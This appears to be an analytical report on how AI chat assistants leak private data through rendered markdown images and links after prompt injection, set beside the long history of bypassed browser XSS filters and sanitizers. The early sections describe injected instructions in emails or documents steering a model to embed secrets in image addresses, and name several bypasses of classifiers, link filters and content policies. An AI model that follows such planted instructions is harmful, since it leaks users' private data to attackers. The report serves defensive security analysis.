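# Denylist Fixes for AI Output Rendering: What Repeated Patches and Bypasses Show

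## How can showing a chatbot's answer send private data to an outsider?

AI chat applications such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini can leak private data to an outsider while displaying an answer, a security flaw called data exfiltration through rendered output. This happens most often because the answer contains a picture that the user's browser has to fetch from another computer. Researchers disclosed the first cases in 2023, in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Vendors have patched the flaw many times since then, and researchers have often found a way around the patch. Web developers had already faced a similar problem with cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack in which an outsider's text runs as code in another person's browser. They wrote filters to catch it, but attackers kept getting past them.

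The leak still turns up regularly. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who reported it to both OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, says in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that there have been dozens of cases since. In December 2026, Cato AI Labs described three more, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), an attacker only had to send an email, which the victim did not even need to open. Microsoft had fixed all three by mid-November. Cato knew of no real attacks, and the "hackers" in the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) were security researchers.

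### From a hidden instruction to a web request

A language model produces only text, so it writes headings, links and images in markdown, a plain-text notation. A part of the application called the renderer turns that notation into what the user sees. An image in markdown consists of a caption and a web address. When the renderer puts the image on the page, the browser contacts that address to fetch the picture without asking the user first, as it does for images on any website.

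That request sends the server the full web address, whether or not a picture exists there. The address can contain more than the server's name. An online shop, for instance, may put a customer's search terms into the address of the results page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly record the addresses people request, so anything private in an address ends up in a log that the site's owner can read.

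Suppose an employee asks an assistant with access to her mailbox to summarise the week's messages, and one of them is from an attacker. The leak then happens as follows.

1. The application joins the text of the messages to the employee's request and passes the whole to the model as one input.
2. The attacker's message contains sentences written as instructions, and the model follows them. This is prompt injection.
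3. On those instructions, the model looks for something private in the material it can read and writes an answer that includes an image. The image's address points to the attacker's server, with the private text inside it.
4. The renderer displays the answer, the browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the data in the server's log.

Microsoft (2025) describes the same sequence and adds detail about the second step. The attacker can hide the instructions from human readers, for example as white text on a white background. The instructions need no special file format and can arrive in a web page, a shared document or the result of a software tool as easily as in an email. The last step can be just as hard to notice. Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* summarises Roman Samoilenko's 2023 demonstration against ChatGPT, which used a one-pixel image.

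The main technical difference from XSS is that none of the attacker's code runs. The browser, the renderer and the server all work as designed. AI applications can also suffer from XSS. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), guidance from a non-profit group for software security, warns that a browser may execute code in a model's output if the application passes that output along unchecked. OWASP's general advice, that developers should treat the model like any other user and not trust its output, covers both problems.

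The programmer Simon Willison, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, says the attack requires three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way of sending data out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, he argues that a chat product meets the third condition just by displaying markdown images. He thinks that only removing one of the three conditions reliably prevents the attack, and that the way out is generally the easiest to remove. An assistant that cannot read private data or outside documents is much less useful, whereas most answers don't need an image from an unknown server.

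### Links, previews and clicks

A link's address can carry private text just as an image's can, but the browser normally makes no request until the user clicks the link. Microsoft lists the two routes separately for this reason. Researchers call the image version "zero-click", and it is more serious because the user has no chance to refuse.

Whether a link needs a click to send data depends on where the answer appears. The messaging services Slack and Discord fetch any address that someone posts so that they can show a title and a small picture beneath it. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains that a chatbot posting into such a channel can leak data through this preview alone. The security company PromptArmor makes the same point about assistants that people use through Telegram, where the preview sends the same kind of request as a click would. The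 same answer may therefore be fairly harmless in a browser tab but leak data immediately in a messaging app. This makes it useful to distinguish requests that software makes automatically, such as those for images, previews and other background loads, from requests that require a person to act.

Microsoft also lists two ways to leak data that do not depend on displaying the answer, so patching the renderer would not stop them. An assistant that can use tools might write private data to a public code repository. It might also leak data one bit at a time if an outsider can observe whether it used a tool.

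### Denylists and allowlists

Most of the fixes in dispute are lists. A denylist, which many products call a blocklist, blocks what is on it and lets everything else through. An allowlist blocks everything except what is on it. CodePath's guide for programmers, *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting*, defines the two by how they treat unlisted inputs by default. That default applies to any input that nobody thought of.

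Okta's *Sanitize Inputs*, a page for software developers, uses the example of an American phone number typed with hyphens, with brackets and a space, or with dots. An allowlist that keeps only digits reduces every version to the same ten digits. A denylist that deletes hyphens, brackets and spaces would clean up the first two versions but leave the dots in the third. The developer could add dots to the list, which would work until somebody typed a slash. The allowlist never needs this kind of repair, though it can damage valid input by stripping the plus sign from an international number or running an extension into the digits before it. Roughly speaking, an allowlist fails by spoiling good input, which users complain about straight away, while a denylist fails by letting bad input through, which can go unnoticed until an attacker looks for the hole.

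MITRE's *CWE-184*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the denylist failure as an "incomplete list of disallowed inputs". MITRE observes that developers may use such a list as a quick fix without addressing the root cause, and that these lists often cover only the best-known bad inputs. It recommends using denylists to detect suspicious activity and lists of acceptable input for protection. It also notes that, in testing, commonly used manipulations may fail while minor variations succeed. Researchers commonly check a vendor's patch by retrying the attack they reported, but if it fails, we have learned little about whether close variations would still work.

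Data can still leak through an allowlisted website, because permission to contact the site covers much of what it does. OpenAI gives the example of redirects, where a trusted site immediately forwards a visitor to a different one, so a check on the first address misses the real destination. A permitted host can relay data to an outsider if it forwards requests to other hosts or records them where the outsider can read them. OpenAI also argues that strict lists of trusted sites produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through without thinking.

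Even a sensible list of either kind can fail through parser disagreement, in which the code that checks a text parses it differently from the code that displays it. MITRE mentions a check for XSS that misses an unusual construct because only one browser supports it.

### Where a fix can act

Defenders can intervene at three points between the attacker's message and the attacker's log: what the model reads, what it writes, and what the browser may load.

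Defences on the reading side are meant to stop the injection itself. Microsoft uses Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. The application can put a random delimiter around the text, insert a special symbol between its words, or encode the whole passage, and it tells the model not to obey anything marked. Microsoft also runs a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes similar classifiers for emails and files in Gemini. Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but are not guaranteed to catch every instance. A classifier behaves like an imprecise denylist, because whatever it fails to recognise goes through. An organisation can also limit the private data the model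 reads. Microsoft, for example, lets customers label files so that Copilot will not summarise them, which reduces what an attacker could take even when the injection works.

On the writing side, the usual tool is a sanitizer, code that removes or rewrites dangerous parts of a text before the application displays it. Google's sanitizer does not render images with outside addresses. Google also checks links with its Safe Browsing service and replaces suspicious ones with a notice. The image rule comes close to removing the ability to load outside images, although it still relies on the sanitizer recognising every one. The link rule is closer to a denylist, since a new address with no bad reputation would presumably pass.

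The last place to stop the leak is the request itself. A site can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), a header that lists the sources the page may load from, and the browser refuses to load from any others. This allowlist applies whatever the model wrote and whatever the sanitizer missed, but a policy on images does nothing about a link that the user clicks. If the application fetches an address itself rather than through the browser, the vendor has to write its own check. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes one for cases where a prompt injection has already succeeded. If information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, the application either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

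Microsoft calls a defence deterministic when its design guarantees that a particular attack will fail, and prefers such defences where they are possible. The guarantee covers only that attack. A CSP, for example, reliably keeps the browser from loading images from unlisted hosts, but it does not control what a listed host does with the requests it receives. Even defences in all three places can fail. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which researchers at Aim Labs got past an injection classifier, a link filter and a CSP.

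A redesign removes the dangerous capability or the path that the data takes, so no screen is needed. Taking away an application's ability to display outside images would be a redesign, but limiting those images to forty approved hosts would still be a screen.

### What counts as a fix, a bypass and a cycle

Vendors and researchers use "fix," "bypass" and "cycle" loosely, so this report defines them to compare AI products with web filters. A fix is a change a vendor makes to stop a particular harm, which is either private data leaving through a displayed answer or, on the web, an outsider's text running as code. A bypass is a published way to cause the same harm again in the same product after a fix meant to prevent it. Every bypass relies on a false assumption in the fix, for instance that a permitted host keeps no record of requests. A cycle is a fix, a bypass of that fix, and the vendor's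 next fix in response. If the vendor does not respond, the bypass still counts and the cycle remains open.

Several things that look like bypasses fall outside this definition, such as a new flaw in an unrelated component. ReLeak had three exits (an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran). The code apparently got out of a sandbox, an isolated space for running programs, that should have blocked outgoing traffic, so that exit would not count as a bypass of a fix to image display. The same original leak in another company's product is a recurrence. Willison's early list includes Google Bard, Writer.com and Amazon Q, and none of those vendors had a fix to bypass. A version of a product that the fix never reached is a gap in coverage, which reflects the vendor's thoroughness and shows very little about whether the fix was sound.

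This report decides whether to count flaws separately or together by following the CVE Program, which assigns public identification numbers to software flaws. CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) direct the organisations that assign the numbers to consider whether flaws can be fixed independently. An older version, CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, tests whether a developer could write a code change that fixes only one bug. ReLeak's exits pass this test because Microsoft closed them on three separate dates, 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, so they count as three flaws under one name. The current rules also treat conditions that depend on one another as a single vulnerability. EchoLeak needed the classifier, the link filter and the CSP all to fail in the same attack, so it counts as one bypass with several broken assumptions.

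Under the rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique also should not usually count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. By the same reasoning, a prompt injection that gets past a classifier counts as a bypass only if the data also has a way out. This standard is somewhat lenient on classifiers, whose failures would otherwise dominate the count, but it keeps the focus on the harm that the fixes were meant to prevent.

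Counts of this kind cannot give a failure rate, because the number of fixes that held is unknown. Vendors sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts. Outsiders may also have to infer part of what a fix changed. When Microsoft told Rehberger in June 2023 that it had fixed Bing Chat, he found that his old attack no longer worked and that a new CSP allowed images from only a few hosts. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* attributes the fix to that policy but notes that Microsoft may have changed other things too.

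## Why were web filters that block known attacks bypassed so often?

Browser makers spent more than a decade trying to stop cross-site scripting by recognising attacks and disabling them. Internet Explorer gained a filter for this in 2008 and Chrome in 2010. Researchers kept finding ways to bypass both filters until Microsoft and Google abandoned them. Filters that websites ran themselves had similar problems.

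The browser filters targeted reflected XSS, in which the attacker puts a script into a link, the victim opens it, and a vulnerable website copies the script into the page it sends back, much as a search page repeats the search term. The filters compared the browser's request with the returned page and disabled any script that seemed to appear in both. They mainly missed two other kinds of XSS. In stored XSS, the attacker saves the script on the website, which then serves it to every visitor. In DOM-based XSS, the page's own code takes text from a source that an outsider controls and runs it. The fault is in the browser's copy of the page, and the server may never receive the script. The filters were denylists because any script they failed to match ran as usual.

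### How a filter misses an attack

The simplest failure is an incomplete list, which MITRE catalogs as CWE-184. According to The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, Chrome's filter of that name did almost no work unless the request contained at least one of four characters (', ", < or >). This saved time, but it was safe only if every attack needed one of the four. *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering*, a paper by Lekies, Stock and Johns for the 2014 Black Hat security conference, showed that on some loosely written pages an attack needs none of them. Such attacks never triggered the filter, even though its later checks would have caught the script.

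Differences in how a filter and a browser interpret a page are harder to repair. Internet Explorer's filter searched the raw text of a page before the browser had interpreted it, so it had to predict which parts the browser would treat as script. Bates, Barth and Jackson (2010), in *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters*, examined that filter and two Firefox add-ons, NoScript and noXSS. In all three they found text that the filter and the browser interpreted differently, though they later found that their attack on NoScript worked only on links within a single site. Internet Explorer's filter, for example, did not decode one unusual character encoding that the browser would decode. A filter can reduce such errors by imitating the browser more closely, but it then repeats much of the browser's work. noXSS, which contained a complete JavaScript parser, made pages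 load 14% more slowly and still missed an attack.

A filter can also check text that later changes. The browser filters looked for the same script in the request and in the page, but the server could change the text in between. Bates and his co-authors found that older versions of PHP, a language for writing websites, added backslashes to incoming text, and that some servers replaced accented characters with a standard form. They made the Auditor ignore backslashes, zeros and all characters outside the basic English set when comparing the two. This covered only the common changes. Lekies and colleagues point out that if an application altered the text in its own way, a difference of one character was enough to break the match.

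Finally, the web platform keeps gaining features. The Auditor compared a page with the latest request, but modern browsers also let a page store data between visits and receive messages from other windows, so a script could arrive without appearing in that request. Researchers also got past the Auditor by using the animation feature of SVG, a newer format for drawings. Google added a special check for this, but Lekies and colleagues got past it too, because the check searched the request for an entire value while the browser acted on only part of it.

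Adding entries to the denylist fixes omissions, but it doesn't help when the filter misreads an existing entry or when a server rewrites the text after filtering. New features may also keep creating omissions indefinitely.

### An invented example

Suppose that 20 markup constructs, such as tags and attributes, can make an outsider's text run as code in a web page. A filter's denylist covers 17 of them, which leaves three gaps. Each year researchers find two gaps, and the vendor correctly adds both to the list. But each year the platform also gains two new constructs that can run code and aren't yet on the list, so the filter still has three gaps.

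After one year, the list blocks 19 of the platform's 22 dangerous constructs. After five years, it blocks 27 of 30. By then the vendor has issued ten correct patches and coverage has risen from 85% to 90%, but there are still three gaps, and an attacker needs only one.

The result depends on the two rates. If the platform stopped growing, the filter would be complete during the second year. If it gained one construct a year instead of two, the gaps would close after three years. Every version of the example has two published bypasses in the first year, so an early count doesn't show whether the filter is nearly finished or never will be. Knowing how fast the platform adds constructs that the filter has to recognise is more useful.

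A rule that instead permits five safe constructs and blocks the rest would still have five entries in year five, and it would have blocked all ten of the new dangerous constructs without anyone having to notice them. But it would also block every harmless construct outside the five, old and new. It protects users only if the five are safe and the platform doesn't give one of them a dangerous new ability. Sanitizers and Content Security Policies built on this principle have had mixed results.

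The example understates the weakness of a denylist because every listed construct in it stays blocked. When the filter and the browser parse the same input differently, an attack that uses a listed construct can still get through.

### The MySpace worm

In the best-known early failure, the filter ran on the website's own server. MySpace, then one of the largest social networks, let members decorate their profiles with HTML, the markup language of web pages, and stripped out the parts it considered dangerous. In October 2005, Samy Kamkar, a 19-year-old programmer, got a script past this filter and into his own profile. When logged-in members viewed the profile, the script sent Kamkar a friend request from their accounts and copied itself into their profiles, from which it spread in the same way. Within about a day it had reached more than a million accounts, and MySpace took the site offline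 to remove it.

MySpace's filter relied on at least two false assumptions. The first was that style settings affected only a page's appearance, but some browsers of the time would run code placed in them. The second was that browsers would recognise a forbidden word only in its normal spelling, but some would rejoin a word that had been broken up. The worm therefore needed both an incomplete denylist and a difference in how the filter and the browser parsed the same text.

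The browser filters that came a few years later would not have stopped the worm, because it used stored XSS. A visitor's request for a profile contained none of the script, so the filters would have had nothing to match.

### Internet Explorer and Edge, 2008 to 2018

Microsoft announced its filter for Internet Explorer 8 in July 2008. Helme's *Edge to remove XSS Auditor* quotes the announcement: "IE simply blocks the malicious script from executing." The filter searched each outgoing request for text that resembled an attack and built a signature from any it found. If the signature matched the returned page, the filter altered the suspicious part so the script would not run.

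Eric Lawrence, a Microsoft engineer who had worked on the browser, explains in text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018) that the filter needed frequent updates because researchers inside and outside Microsoft kept finding ways around it. Attackers could test their scripts against it in private before using them, and Microsoft took at least a few months to ship a new version of the browser, so a working bypass stayed useful for a long time.

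In *Information theft attacks abusing browser's XSS filter* (2016), Takeshi Terada of the Japanese security company MBSD lists bypasses of Internet Explorer's filter from 2009 and 2015 and notes that these are only a small selection. In April 2010, Microsoft was preparing another update after two researchers, David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava, described the filter's weaknesses at a conference (Prince, *Microsoft to Update XSS Filter to Address Black Hat Attack*, 2010). In December 2015, Microsoft patched a further problem reported by Masato Kinugawa, who said the patch covered only some of the methods in the report.

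Some of the gaps were deliberate. To avoid breaking ordinary websites, Microsoft's filter ignored requests that came from within the same site. Bates and his co-authors noted that an attacker could use this exemption by injecting a link instead of a script. When the user clicked the link, the second request appeared to come from the site, so the filter let it through. Checking those requests too would have closed the gap but caused more false alarms.

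Microsoft retired its filter after accidentally breaking it, rather than because of any particular bypass. In April 2018 it rebuilt the way its newer browser, Edge, downloads pages, and the change reversed the filter's exemption. The filter now checked requests from within a site and skipped those from other sites, which it was meant to check. Many bug reports followed. That July the researcher Gareth Heyes noticed that the protection had disappeared, as PortSwigger's *XSS protection disappears from Microsoft Edge* reported, and Microsoft confirmed that it was retiring the filter. Lawrence says the team concluded while working on the fault that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits. The October 2018 update to Windows 10 removed it from Edge.

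### Chrome's XSS Auditor, 2010 to 2019

Google's filter, the Auditor, came out of research by Bates, Barth and Jackson. Their main idea was to move the check to a point between the browser's HTML parser and its JavaScript engine. The Auditor therefore analyzed the page as the browser had already interpreted it, instead of predicting how the browser would interpret it. This dealt with the most serious parser disagreements, and it was also fast.

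They had also considered a filter that lets the script run and tries to stop private data from leaving. They rejected it because a script can send data out through the trusted website itself. On many sites, the script could save the data in the attacker's account, where the attacker could later log in and read it.

To estimate how much the Auditor would cover, Bates and colleagues took a random sample of 330 publicly reported flaws from an online archive. They excluded those that were dead, repaired or not XSS, which left 145. Of these, 96.5% were of a type the filter was designed to block, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks it stopped. The archive also favoured flaws that are easy to find, as they acknowledge. After an early version broke Facebook's chat feature, they dropped one class of flaw from the filter's coverage, since they had found no example of it among the 145.

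The filter's designers expected outsiders to find more attacks that it missed. They thought these misses would come from coding errors, which Google could fix through automatic updates without changing the design. Google shipped the filter in Chrome 4 in January 2010. In Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2010), Adam Barth called it experimental, said that Google already knew a few ways around it, and invited people to report more.

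Barth (2011), in *[meta] XSSAuditor should have fewer false negatives*, wrote that the filter raised very few false alarms but missed a number of attacks. Barth had opened this ticket by August 2011 to collect the misses for WebKit, the browser engine that Chrome then shared with Safari. The ticket's final status is "won't fix", perhaps only because WebKit later dropped the filter.

The 2014 Black Hat study tested the expectation about coding errors most directly. Lekies, Stock and Johns read the Auditor's code and found 17 flaws, 13 of them in how it matched text. They then modified a browser to track outside text, character by character, to the point where a page ran it as code, and used it to collect 1,602 real DOM-based flaws on 958 domains among the 10,000 most visited websites. They used a program to write an attack for each flaw, fitted to the spot where the text landed. The attacks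 got past the Auditor for 73% of the flaws, on 81% of the domains.

Google had never claimed that the Auditor covered DOM-based XSS, so 73% is not a bypass rate for the attacks it was meant to stop. Lekies and colleagues say that most of their techniques should also work against reflected XSS, but they did not measure this. Their analysis of causes seems more important than the percentages. They thought that Google could probably fix some of the 17 flaws, but that others were inherent in comparing text. For example, if an attacker splits a script between two parts of a request and the page joins them with text of its own, the finished script appears nowhere in the request. Bates and his co-authors had declared such cases out of scope in 2010. Both groups therefore recognized the limit, but they disagreed about how much it mattered.

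A 2017 paper showed that attackers could also bypass filters with script gadgets, which are pieces of legitimate code in a website's JavaScript framework, a ready-made library for building pages. A gadget reads ordinary-looking markup and turns it into running code after the filter has checked it. No list of dangerous markup could have anticipated the gadgets, because each framework defines what its own markup does. In the paper's tests, gadgets bypassed the Auditor in 13 of 16 frameworks. That figure doesn't measure the share of websites exposed, since an attacker also needs a site that uses the framework and has an injection flaw. Frederik Braun, a browser security engineer, cites the paper in a 2019 post calling for the Auditor's removal.

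Google's own survey came closest to testing the Auditor for its real purpose. In 2018 Vela Nava, who had attacked Microsoft's filter years earlier and was now a security engineer at Google, described a three-month survey of XSS bugs in Google's products. It included only bugs for which the Auditor had caught at least one attempted attack. Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (2019) quotes him as saying that the team "were able to find bypasses to all of them". He didn't say how many bugs there were, and Google's security staff are far more skilled than the average attacker. Still, the survey showed that the Auditor could catch one attack on a bug and miss another.

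By then bypasses were easy to find. ZDNet's *Google to remove Chrome's built-in XSS protection (XSS Auditor)* reports that its journalist found ten in two minutes with a web search. On 15 July 2019, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019) proposed removing the filter and gave five short reasons, starting with "Bypasses abound". Google disabled the filter in August and removed it in Chrome 78. WebKit kept its version longer. *Intent to Remove* (Fulgham, 2021) announced that version's removal, calling its benefit small and "perhaps nonexistent".

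### False alarms, leaks and changes of mode

Sepez's other four reasons were about harm the filter did. It stopped some legitimate sites from working, it had no good way to respond when it detected something, it leaked information between sites, and the leaks were hard to fix.

False alarms were unavoidable because the filter could not determine whether a script in the page had come from the request. Someone editing a web page through an online form, for instance, may send a script to the server and legitimately get it back. The Chromium Projects advised developers of such sites to encode the text first or switch the Auditor off.

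An attacker could also trigger a false alarm on purpose. Suppose a bank's page contains a script that protects it from misuse. The attacker links to that page and includes a copy of the script in the request. Because the script appears in both the request and the page, the filter treats it as injected and disables it. The consequences were worse in Internet Explorer, because its filter altered the raw text of the page and could change how the browser interpreted everything after that point. Researchers used this to create XSS on websites that had no such flaw. Google, YouTube and Blogger responded by turning off Internet Explorer's filter for their pages.

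Microsoft and Google then offered a stricter mode that blanked the whole page instead of disabling part of it. This stopped the page from running anything, but the blanking itself could reveal information about the page to an attacker who detected it. In 2014 Terada reported such a flaw in Chrome. The attacker guesses a secret that appears inside a script on the victim's page, puts the guess into a request, and checks whether the filter reacts. If it does, the guess was right. The attack worked only under several conditions, including that the secret had few possible values.

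These leaks led to a series of patches separate from those for bypasses. Google changed how a blocked page looked from outside so that other sites could not detect the block. In 2015 Heyes still detected it by counting the frames, or embedded pages, inside the blocked page. Web standards let any site read that number, so Google could only partly fix the problem. Microsoft made Internet Explorer match text more loosely after ten suspicious attempts, so that it also reacted to wrong guesses and its reactions revealed less. An attacker with ten or fewer possibilities to try could still succeed.

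Chrome changed the Auditor's default setting twice, and each setting had one of these problems. The Auditor at first disabled only the suspicious script. Chrome 57 switched to blocking the whole page because attackers had been using the filter to remove scripts selectively. Chrome 74 switched back in April 2019. ZDNet attributes the reversal to complaints about false alarms, while Braun's timeline places it shortly after the discovery of another leak. Both may have contributed, since Sepez lists both problems. Google announced the Auditor's removal three months after the reversal.

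In 2016, when the filter was still in use, Terada at MBSD similarly found no setting that was right for every site. Turning the filter off removed its protection, disabling single scripts could create new flaws, and blocking pages could leak data. Of the ten most visited sites, four chose blocking, five kept the default and Facebook turned the filter off.

The filter may also have made websites slower to fix their own flaws. Vela Nava said Google had trouble explaining to developers why they should fix a bug when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack.

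### Was it only ever a safety net?

Despite the long list of bypasses, people who defended the filters could reasonably say that nobody had promised to stop every attack. David Ross, who created Microsoft's filter, wrote in 2008 that it "is not, and will never be, an XSS panacea". Bates and his co-authors called browser filters a second line of defence and warned developers not to rely on them. Justin Schuh of Google, quoted in *Understanding XSS Auditor*, described the Auditor as an extra safety net that was "not intended as a strong security mechanism". Google therefore treated bypasses as ordinary bugs and paid no rewards for them.

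The record mostly supports this as a description of what the vendors intended, though Microsoft was less consistent than Google. According to MBSD, Microsoft accepted at least one pure bypass, which Terada had reported in 2014, as a security vulnerability. The sentence Helme quotes from the 2008 announcement also doesn't read much like a warning that the filter was only a safety net.

If most attackers copy old scripts and never test them, a filter that any expert can bypass might still protect a lot of people. Terada believed that the filters had stopped some attacks, but gave no figures. Vela Nava said that Google had found no evidence of the Auditor stopping any XSS. That is weaker evidence against the Auditor than it sounds, because failed attacks usually leave little trace, and a filter that can't tell a real attack from a coincidence can't give a reliable count of the attacks it stopped.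 Still, Google ran both the browser and many of the world's most attacked websites, so it was probably better placed than anyone to find such evidence. I think the filters may have been useful, but nobody managed to show a benefit in about ten years.

A safety net also must not cause harm, and the defence of the filter is weakest on this point. Google knew about bypasses on the day it launched the Auditor and kept it on by default for nine years, so bypasses alone were evidently tolerable. The side effects were harder to accept because they exposed websites that had no XSS flaw and whose owners had never asked for the filter. Medley's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 78*, Google's notice to developers, cites both leaks between sites and widely known bypasses as reasons for the removal. Mike West, who approved the proposal for Chrome, wrote that he wished Google could have made the filter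 work, but that removal seemed right given the leaks.

Chrome still uses denylists where a missing entry does less harm. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* describes one that stops websites from opening sensitive system files, and says that a missing entry does not count as a security bug. A website can reach a file this way only if the user has picked it, so the list is a second safeguard after the user's choice. For downloads, Chrome has by default checked unlisted file types with Google's Safe Browsing service since version 74, which prevents large-scale abuse of a type that Google had not anticipated.

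## Did allowlists and redesign end the cycle on the web?

Allowlists and redesign ended the cycle in some places, but XSS is still one of the most common flaws on the web as a whole. Sanitizers and Content Security Policies built on allowlists blocked attacks their developers hadn't anticipated, but researchers still found bypasses. Sometimes a browser parsed approved markup differently the second time, and sometimes an approved host served an attacker's script. Redesign worked much better at Google, which reports almost no XSS in the applications it built that way.

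### How approved markup becomes dangerous

The security company Cure53 maintains DOMPurify, a popular sanitizer. Unlike MySpace's filter, DOMPurify keeps only the elements and attributes on its allowlist. An application typically uses it in four steps.

1. The browser parses the outsider's text into a tree of elements, such as paragraphs, links and images.
2. DOMPurify deletes everything in the tree that is not on the allowlist.
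3. The browser turns the cleaned tree back into text.
4. The application inserts that text into the page, and the browser parses it again.

DOMPurify checks the tree from the first parse, but the browser displays the tree from the second. In mutation XSS the two trees differ, and plain text in the first becomes a working element in the second. This is a parser disagreement, even though the same browser does both parses.

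In *Helping secure DOMPurify*, Bentkowski says the usual cause is that a web page can mix HTML with two other languages, SVG for drawings and MathML for formulas. DOMPurify permits all three by default, which makes its job harder than that of most sanitizers. Their rules differ. Inside a style element, for example, HTML allows only text, while MathML allows further elements, so the same characters can be harmless text in one language and a live image in the other. The attacker must make the browser switch languages between the first parse and the second.

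Bentkowski describes two DOMPurify bypasses that relied on the browser parsing the sanitized markup a second time. In the first, a drawing contained a stray closing tag. Chrome and Safari used to create a paragraph there, although the HTML standard doesn't allow one. On the second parse the paragraph ended the drawing, so the browser parsed everything after it as HTML. The other bypass used the way browsers move content that doesn't belong in a table to just before the table. After one such move, an element that had been HTML in the first tree became MathML in the second. Every element's name was on DOMPurify's allowlist, but the check didn't account for an approved element changing meaning between parses.

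### DOMPurify's fixes since 2020

Securitum published Bentkowski's version of the table bypass in *Mutation XSS via namespace confusion* in September 2020. DOMPurify's first patch searched text for signs of a coming mutation. PortSwigger's *Bypassing DOMPurify again with mutation XSS* explains how a researcher then got past it by hiding the dangerous part in a comment, which the patch didn't search. The library had an allowlist, but this patch was a small denylist, and it failed the same way the web filters did.

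Bentkowski, who by then had published several bypasses, proposed a fix for the whole class. DOMPurify now checks which language each element belongs to and whether the element may appear where it does. It allows only a short list of ways to switch from one language to another, and it deletes any element that switches in a different way. The allowlist now covers the relations between elements as well as their names.

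That dealt with the 2020 attacks, but not with every kind of mutation. In 2024 researchers found bypasses that relied on how elements were nested. Tenable's *CVE-2024-47875* (2024) records one rated 10 out of 10 on one severity scale and 7.9 on a newer one. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package* describes another attack that got around the limit DOMPurify had added on nesting depth.

Two later flaws came from a denylist inside the sanitizer DOMPurify. If an application places sanitized text inside certain elements, the text can close the element early and escape from it. DOMPurify checked for this using a list of element names. The list lacked one name until version 3.2.7, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-15599* (2026), and five others until version 3.3.2, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-0540* (2026).

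By late November 2026, GitLab listed 21 DOMPurify advisories for the year. Most concern optional settings, so an application that uses the defaults would avoid them. Seven involve a mode in which DOMPurify edits a live page directly. Three involve a mode for template languages, which Cure53 advises against using in production. Two of the 21 are described as incomplete fixes of earlier patches. In one, which OSV's *GHSA-cmwh-pvxp-8882* (2026) dates to June, version 3.4.7 was supposed to stop a one-time exception to the allowlist from becoming permanent, but applications that set their options in a different way skipped the new code. Closer scrutiny may partly explain the number of advisories, but the cycle of patches and bypasses continues in the library's optional settings.

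An allowlist also has to grow if users want new features. In May 2026 DOMPurify added a new HTML element to its default list, as NewReleases' *npm dompurify 3.4.4* shows. The next release fixed a bypass that allowing the element had made possible, according to the release notes in *Compare Versions*.

Some failures are outside the sanitizer's control. Cure53's documentation for DOMPurify warns that an application can undo the cleaning by editing the text afterwards. Servers have no browser, so a sanitizer running there needs a substitute parser. Old versions of jsdom, the usual choice, can let XSS through even if DOMPurify works correctly. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) finds that server-side sanitizers and browsers often build different trees from the same markup. Mutation XSS has also affected Mozilla's Bleach, Google's Caja and Google Search, according to SonarSource.

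Compared with the browser filters, the allowlist mostly solved the problem of omissions and delayed the problem of new features. It did little about parser disagreement or text that changes after the check.

### Trusted hosts with unsafe scripts

A Content Security Policy can also list the hosts whose scripts a page may run, which should block an attacker's scripts. Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google tested this defense in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016). They searched an index of about 106 billion web pages and found a policy on 3.9 billion of them. Removing duplicates left 26,011 distinct policies, which they checked automatically for known weaknesses. An attacker who had already found an injection flaw could have bypassed 94.72% of these policies.

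That famous figure is weaker evidence about host lists than it seems. Of the 22,425 policies meant to stop XSS, 87.63% allowed inline scripts, which are written directly into the page and come from no host. Under those policies, an injected inline script could run regardless of which hosts were listed. Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest that some of these sites were still rewriting their pages to work without inline scripts.

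The 2,437 strict policies are a better test because they contained no blanket permission of this kind. The researchers could still get past 51.05% of them. In 41.65% of the strict policies, at least one trusted host was unsafe. The other failures came from a missing rule for plug-ins such as Flash, which browsers have since dropped. The 41.65% figure therefore matters most today. Weichselbaum and colleagues consider it a minimum because their program checked for only a few kinds of unsafe content.

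A host could be unsafe without having a flaw of its own. The most common problem was a data service that builds a small script on request and lets the caller choose which function it runs. Other hosts stored a copy of AngularJS, a framework that turns markup into running code, much like the script gadgets that got past Chrome's XSS Auditor. Browsers were also lenient about file types, so they could sometimes run a user's upload or an error message as a script. These services worked as intended, and their owners often didn't know that another site's security depended on them, so they had no reason to change anything.

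Bypasses were especially common on popular hosts. Of the 15 hosts that sites trusted most often, 12 allowed a full bypass and two allowed one if the policy had another common weakness. The researchers' program found no problem with the remaining host. Sites could try to trust only one folder on a host, but attackers could get around this with a redirect, because the standard ignores the folder after a redirect. This is deliberate, since checking the folder would reveal private information about where the user had been sent.

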